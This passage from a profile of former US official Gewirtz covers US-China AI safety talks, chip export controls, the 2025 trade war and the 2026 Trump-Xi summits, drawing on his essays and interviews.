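Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Chhabra led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The other Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, but the statement does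 not name them. China sent officials from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The two sides described their approaches to AI safety. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Americans then complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Neither government announced an agreement.

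When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they did agree that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. He was concerned about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

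This was a modest result, because the statement includes no way to verify compliance and does not limit any system that either country was building. But a reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had recently declined to sign a similar commitment in Seoul, so the Americans did get China to change its position.

The readout does not list who attended. If Gewirtz had already succeeded Beran, his team would normally have prepared Biden for the meeting. The best evidence that he did this kind of work is his own recollection, in an interview with Schneider and Chow (2026), *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago*, of preparing Biden, Sullivan and Blinken for "their meetings with the Chinese". He did not say which meetings, or which job he held at the time.

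He remembered thinking about how much the Chinese side would learn. Its officials were "getting information from these interactions" about how Americans saw the issues, even though there was "very low to almost no trust" between the governments. This fits his 2020 argument that Chinese leaders were acting on a belief in American decline. If they were, a meeting could be useful even without an agreement, because it was a chance to correct that belief, or at least to avoid confirming it.

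### What he said in public

NSC directors rarely speak on the record, and Gewirtz's fullest public remarks in office date from while he was at the State Department. On March 22, 2023, he recorded a podcast about China and the Middle East with Chris Backemeyer, a colleague who worked on the region. The Atlantic Council's *Show notes and Transcript Episode 15* (2023) gives the full text.

Gewirtz described China as the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the capability to reshape the international order. He said Beijing envisioned a world "where might makes right". He summed up the American strategy as "invest, align and compete", which meant building strength at home, working with allies, and using both advantages to compete with China. The administration did not expect other countries to share its whole assessment of China. It wanted to give them better choices, so that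 opaque Chinese loans were not their only offer. He had heard "buyer's remorse" from some who had accepted such loans.

Much of this was the administration's standard language, so it would be a mistake to treat it as Gewirtz's personal views. Blinken had used the same three verbs in a May 2022 speech and also said, as Gewirtz did here, that Washington could not rely on Beijing to change its trajectory. Such lines are also more pessimistic than Gewirtz's 2020 writing, which held out some hope that a visible American recovery might change Beijing's behavior.

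One passage in the podcast sounds more like his own work. He said China's stated goal was to make other countries more dependent on it while becoming less dependent on them. His essay on interdependence had traced the same strategy through Chinese sources. Here he applied it to the Middle East, warning that Beijing could turn "seemingly benign economic connections" into a means of coercion.

He also argued for continued diplomacy. He criticized China for suspending climate talks with the United States in 2022, but wanted the two countries to cooperate on climate, health and food security. He did not mention semiconductors or AI in his answers. That November he was to speak at Harvard on China's global ambitions and the response of the United States and its allies, with Rana Mitter moderating, according to the Fairbank Center's *Critical Issues Confronting China* (2023).

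### How the measures compare with his 2019 proposals

Gewirtz set out a program for technology competition in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, and the administration later carried out much of it.

| What he proposed in 2019 | What happened under Biden |
|---|---|
| More scrutiny of Chinese investment and of American companies' work in China | Adopted in part. A 2023 executive order also began restricting American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology |
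| Talks with China on rules for emerging technologies | One round on AI, in 2024, and the nuclear statement |
| A National Emerging Technology Council | Not created. The NSC had its own technology office |
| Decoupling only where civilian and military uses are hardest to separate | Official policy, under the slogan "small yard, high fence" |
| Different treatment for private and state-dominated Chinese industries | Not adopted in the October 2022 chip rules |
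| More money for science, with better education, infrastructure and immigration policy | Large laws on infrastructure (2021) and on chips and science (2022), but less research money than Congress had authorized and no major immigration law |

Many people in both parties wanted to invest more at home and screen Chinese money more closely, so the match between his views and the administration's policies does not show that he persuaded anyone. As early as March 2021, the Institute for China-America Studies noted how closely his views agreed with Sullivan's, so they may have done more to get him the job than to shape policy once he had it.

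The chip rules did not follow Gewirtz's distinction between private and state-led industry. Suppliers applying for licenses faced a "presumption of denial" if the factory was Chinese-owned, whether the owner was private or part of the state, while the department would decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinationals. Officials who doubted that any large Chinese technology company could refuse the Party's demands would have seen little point in Gewirtz's distinction.

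The order of events also differed from his 2019 essay, which put talks alongside the defensive measures. The administration imposed the chip controls 19 months before the Geneva meeting, and by the time of the meeting they were one of China's main complaints. He had warned in the same essay that Chinese leaders would react strongly to any threat to their technological rise, and at Lima Xi raised the controls with Biden in his opening remarks. Sullivan replied that they covered a very small part of the two countries' trade and that the next administration should keep them.

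## What has he done and argued since leaving government?

Since leaving the White House in January 2025, Gewirtz has publicly argued that the Trump administration is handling China badly. In his view, Washington fought China with tariffs, lost, and neglected stronger tools. He also thinks the administration is damaging the sources of American power, including the country's lead in AI.

His main post is senior research scholar at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs. Macro Advisory Partners, a consultancy where he is a senior advisor, also lists him as a senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center on US-China Relations, a non-resident fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, and a member of the faculty advisory committee of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. He was still at Columbia in June 2026, when WBUR's *China's take on the Trump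 summit* (2026) featured him, and there is no sign of a change since. He does not appear to have published a book since 2022.

### Why the tariffs failed

Gewirtz made his fullest argument ten months after he left office, in *How to Win the Economic War with China*, an essay for TIME (Fishman and Gewirtz, 2025). He and his co-author, Edward Fishman, tried to explain how China had come out ahead in that year's trade war. Fishman is a colleague at Columbia and wrote *Chokepoints*, a book on American economic warfare.

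President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025. The American trade deficit with China was nearly $300 billion in 2024, so Washington had far more imports to tax than Beijing did, and Trump thought this gave him an unbeatable weapon. But tariffs that high nearly stopped trade. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, conceded that they were "the equivalent of an embargo". American stocks plunged, fears of a recession grew, and the administration quickly retreated.

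China's exports to the United States also fell steeply, but its total exports grew. China found new markets for more than 80% of the goods it had sold to Americans. Gewirtz had noted a similar pattern after Trump's first tariffs.

China's export controls were harder to get around. A Chinese exporter who loses American customers can look for others, but a carmaker that runs out of magnets has almost nowhere else to buy them, because China has a near-monopoly on these and on the critical minerals used in cars, clean energy equipment and many other products. China tightened its controls on both in two stages, in spring and autumn. Ford's chief executive said that his company had had to shut factories.

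Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China postponed its newest mineral controls. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). The month-old rule had extended American export restrictions from blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. China had used its mineral controls to win relief from an American export control, which supports the essay's claim that Beijing now had the upper hand. Fishman and Gewirtz feared that China would next use the same threat to oppose American support for Taiwan, or penalties for helping Russia.

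They thought the United States would need three to five years to break the minerals chokepoint, even in the best case, though they did not explain the estimate. They welcomed Washington's investments in two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and Vulcan Elements, and its minerals agreements with Australia and Southeast Asian countries. But they thought new supplies would come too late to help in the next confrontation, so they wanted Washington to prepare threats of its own.

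The essay identified three American chokepoints, with figures as of November 2025:

| Chokepoint | Evidence that China still depended on it |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States produced 25 times as many high-end AI chips as China that year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it was short of chips |
| Software and cloud services | Chinese companies still used American chip-design software and cloud computing to build advanced AI |
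| The dollar | China settled about two-thirds of its foreign trade in dollars |

Fishman and Gewirtz considered the dollar the most powerful of these. Washington had never imposed full blocking sanctions, which cut a target off from the dollar system, on any major Chinese company, but they wanted Beijing to believe that Washington might.

As evidence that such pressure works, they cited the 2018 ban on sales to ZTE, which nearly put the company out of business and led Xi to appeal to Trump personally. In 2020, however, Gewirtz had treated the ban as the turning point in China's push for self-reliance. Both accounts are plausible, because the ban worked immediately but also gave China a strong reason to protect itself against another one.

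The essay says less about what would happen if China defied the threat. If the United States imposed blocking sanctions on a large Chinese company, Beijing could well cut off minerals again, and by the essay's estimate the United States could not replace them for years.

### What has happened to chip controls since

Less than two months after the essay, Washington eased its control over one of these chokepoints. The Commerce Department had presumed it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. On January 15, 2026, it began considering them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen for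 unauthorized remote users.

Beijing then declined to let Chinese companies buy the H200. The two sides were still at an impasse over the chip when Trump visited China in May, joined at the last minute by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A month later, Bresnick (2026) wrote in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China had still not approved any imports, although officials were considering allowing them for advanced research.

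Washington has been stricter about access from outside China. At the end of May, the Commerce Department issued guidance on sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) traced that gap to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of worldwide access to AI chips. In November 2026, the department went further and restricted remote use. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described the rule as closing a loophole that had let Chinese companies use chips they could not legally import. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule also requires licenses for five more countries.

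A year earlier, Fishman and Gewirtz had named cloud computing among the things Beijing feared losing. Policy has moved toward their position on cloud computing but away from it on direct sales.

### The "stalemate summit"

Gewirtz gave a long interview to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He predicted a "stalemate summit", drawing on Mao's description of stalemate as a stage of conflict in which fighting continues at a lower intensity. Xi wanted calm to gain time and build up China's strength, while Trump wanted a success to announce during a difficult war with Iran. Gewirtz said it was "boosterism" to call the summit the most important meeting since Nixon's visit in 1972.

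Gewirtz worried more about American concessions to Beijing, especially over Taiwan, than about a quarrel. Washington says it does not support Taiwanese independence, and Beijing wants it to say that it opposes independence. Gewirtz argued that this difference matters to the people of Taiwan, though some Americans regard it as trivial, and that China aimed to demoralize the Taiwanese gradually before their presidential election in 2028.

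In the interview, Gewirtz also added a condition to his TIME essay, saying that a chokepoint is worth little if a government lacks the political will to use it and keep using it. He again drew on Mao, who called the atom bomb a "paper tiger" because the people, not one or two weapons, decide a war. Gewirtz thought Mao "literally wrong" about nuclear weapons but right that staying power matters as much as capability. His examples were Trump's tariffs and, potentially, the relaxed chip controls. He also worried that polarization would prevent either American party from sustaining a long effort.

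His argument is sensible, but the tariffs are a poor example of it. The TIME essay described them as a bad weapon that hurt Americans while China sold its goods elsewhere. If that is right, more determination would only have made the failure worse. The chip controls are a better example, because the United States still had the advantage when it began to give some of it away.

Gewirtz said a lull in tensions could serve the United States well if it spent the time strengthening itself, but he argued that Trump was doing the opposite. He said the war in Iran had alienated partners and used up munitions. At home, the administration had just had a "spectacular blowup" with Anthropic, which he said had the world's best AI models. He had made a similar case to The Wire China in June 2025, when he explained why Beijing was content to watch the United States dismantle its own sources of strength.

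Jordan Schneider, the host, suggested that the Anthropic dispute might be a blip. Gewirtz partly agreed, but said that officials in Beijing were probably also reading too much into such events. He quoted Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who had written that American society was "fracturing at an accelerated pace". Gewirtz called this propaganda, but feared that Xi was hearing much the same in private. This extends his 2020 argument about China's belief that America is in decline.

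To test his assumptions, Gewirtz imagined two officials briefing Xi on the Iran war. One would say that China could endure the disruption better than almost any other country, that the world was buying more Chinese clean energy technology, and that American weapons had left Asia. The other would point to more expensive oil products, weaker export markets, China's failure to protect its friends, and the performance of American forces, including their use of AI. Gewirtz found the first briefing more persuasive.

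A month after the interview, Washington clashed with Anthropic again. On June 12 it placed the company's two most capable models under export controls, the first time it had restricted a leading AI model rather than the chips it runs on, according to NCUSCR (2026), a nonprofit that works on US-China relations. Washington later lifted the controls. Such episodes lend some support to Gewirtz's charge, but the United States kept its lead in large, sophisticated models that act as agents, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), published later in June. The paper put China ahead in AI for physical machines.

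The summits of 2026 have looked more like a stalemate than a repeat of 1972. In Beijing, Trump called Xi "a great leader", while Xi spoke in more measured terms about stability. Afterwards, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date, and the United States did not at first issue a matching statement. The two governments launched the dialogue when Xi visited Washington on September 24. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists new trade and investment mechanisms among the other results, but Taiwan and technology competition remained unresolved. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Gewirtz does not appear to have commented publicly on the September summit.

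### His views on AI safety

Gewirtz discussed AI at greater length in the second half of the interview, which ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reproduces. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, joined him.

Gewirtz said the Biden administration had "pushed hard" to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda. By his account, Beijing was unreceptive at first, partly because it resented the export controls. It became more willing once it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. As a former official, he was describing his own side's efforts, and he claimed only that the subject reached the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the talks that followed, in Geneva in 2024, "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

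The Trump administration at first mocked AI safety, but Gewirtz thought officials had changed their minds because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model has found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, so officials could no longer treat dangerous capabilities as a distant problem. Gewirtz argued that more capable models in either the United States or China increase vulnerability, danger and the opportunity for misuse. He thought some people in both countries had "fantasized" that they could become so dominant that safety would matter less.

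He also expected the Communist Party to regulate AI more strictly. It had once left China's internet companies mostly alone as long as they censored, then cracked down on the whole sector when it recognized financial, social and political risks. Its regulation of AI still focused mainly on censorship. Unlike in the internet case, though, Beijing was also stopping Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, to avoid giving Washington leverage.

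Gewirtz and Sheehan disagreed about why China worries less than the United States about AI helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sheehan suggested that Americans expect attacks by foreign terrorists and China's leaders mostly do not, though he called the idea "half-baked". Gewirtz called it "a bad take". He said the Party sees itself as "profoundly under siege" and plans for the worst more than any other government he could think of. He attributed its lack of concern to its assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities, and thought those assumptions might be changing.

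Sheehan replied that the Party's paranoia is mainly about the United States, not terrorist groups. Gewirtz did not fully address that point, but he proposed a way to test it. Japan has suffered a sarin gas attack, so if experience of terrorism drives concern, the Japanese should be unusually anxious about AI and such weapons. The answer matters for diplomacy because evidence of what the models can do might be enough to change minds in Beijing if Gewirtz is right, but probably would not be if Sheehan is.

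Gewirtz doubted that these weapons were among most Americans' main worries about AI, and thought deepfakes and harm to children had done more to alarm the public. He said loss of human control was perhaps the national security establishment's most fundamental concern. He does not appear to have said how likely he thinks it is, or to have commented on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

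### His defense of Biden's approach

In the TIME essay, Fishman and Gewirtz credited Biden with a "steady, methodical approach" of investing at home, putting tariffs on selected goods such as electric vehicles, and restricting the riskiest exports, such as advanced chips. They argued this approach was working because Americans could bear the adjustment, many allies took part, and China did not escalate quickly. In 2023, China did begin restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but this was mild compared with its actions in 2025.

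Some critics think the chip controls defeat their own purpose. Huang has called them "a failure" that gave China more incentive to develop its own industry, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He has an interest in the matter, since the controls cost Nvidia sales, but Asia Times (2026) also reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only speed up self-sufficiency. Gewirtz's own 2019 warning about how Beijing would react to such pressure gives these critics some support.

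He has not answered Huang directly. The TIME essay says that China remains highly dependent on American chips and software "despite its best efforts". This shows that the controls still hurt, but it doesn't rule out that they affect those efforts. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes the stronger argument that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not the controls are loose, because it knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Beijing has told data center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, but Huawei was due to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

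Beijing's conduct since January 2026 is good evidence for Bresnick's view, because Washington offered to sell better chips and China held back from buying them. Gewirtz's history of "catch up and surpass" suggests that the drive for self-reliance long predates the controls. Still, the 2022 restrictions may have made it more urgent, and relaxing them would not necessarily undo that.

Other critics want tighter controls. According to Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator urged Congress in April 2026 to make sure the government rigorously enforces the ban on selling advanced chips to China. Bresnick wants stricter rules as well as better enforcement, citing large-scale smuggling and the fact that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in other countries, but he regards controls as a way to buy time.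 It is fair to criticize the methodical approach for these gaps, because the Biden administration left remote access open and issued the AI Diffusion Rule only in its last days.

Gewirtz's case for gradual steps is partly a response to this camp. The controls work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree to hurt their own companies' business in China, and allies are more likely to keep cooperating when Washington moves slowly. He has not said how he would have closed the gaps. Still, his recent views are closer to this camp's than to Huang's, since he sees relaxing chip controls as a possible failure of will and wants Washington to have tougher measures ready.

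Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics, would rather the United States cooperate with China on AI safety, according to a summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026). After a reporting trip to four Chinese cities, he argued in the New York Times that the two countries were already tied in the AI race and that Chinese companies had got around the chip bans by renting computing power abroad. CFR's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for cooperation.

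Gewirtz also favors talks on AI safety, and helped to pursue them in government. Unlike Mallaby, he expects the rivalry to continue while the United States and China talk, and he wants to keep the leverage that chips provide. In his account of the Biden years, China resented the chip controls but eventually agreed to talk while they were still in force. Mallaby's side could fairly answer that the one meeting that resulted achieved very little.
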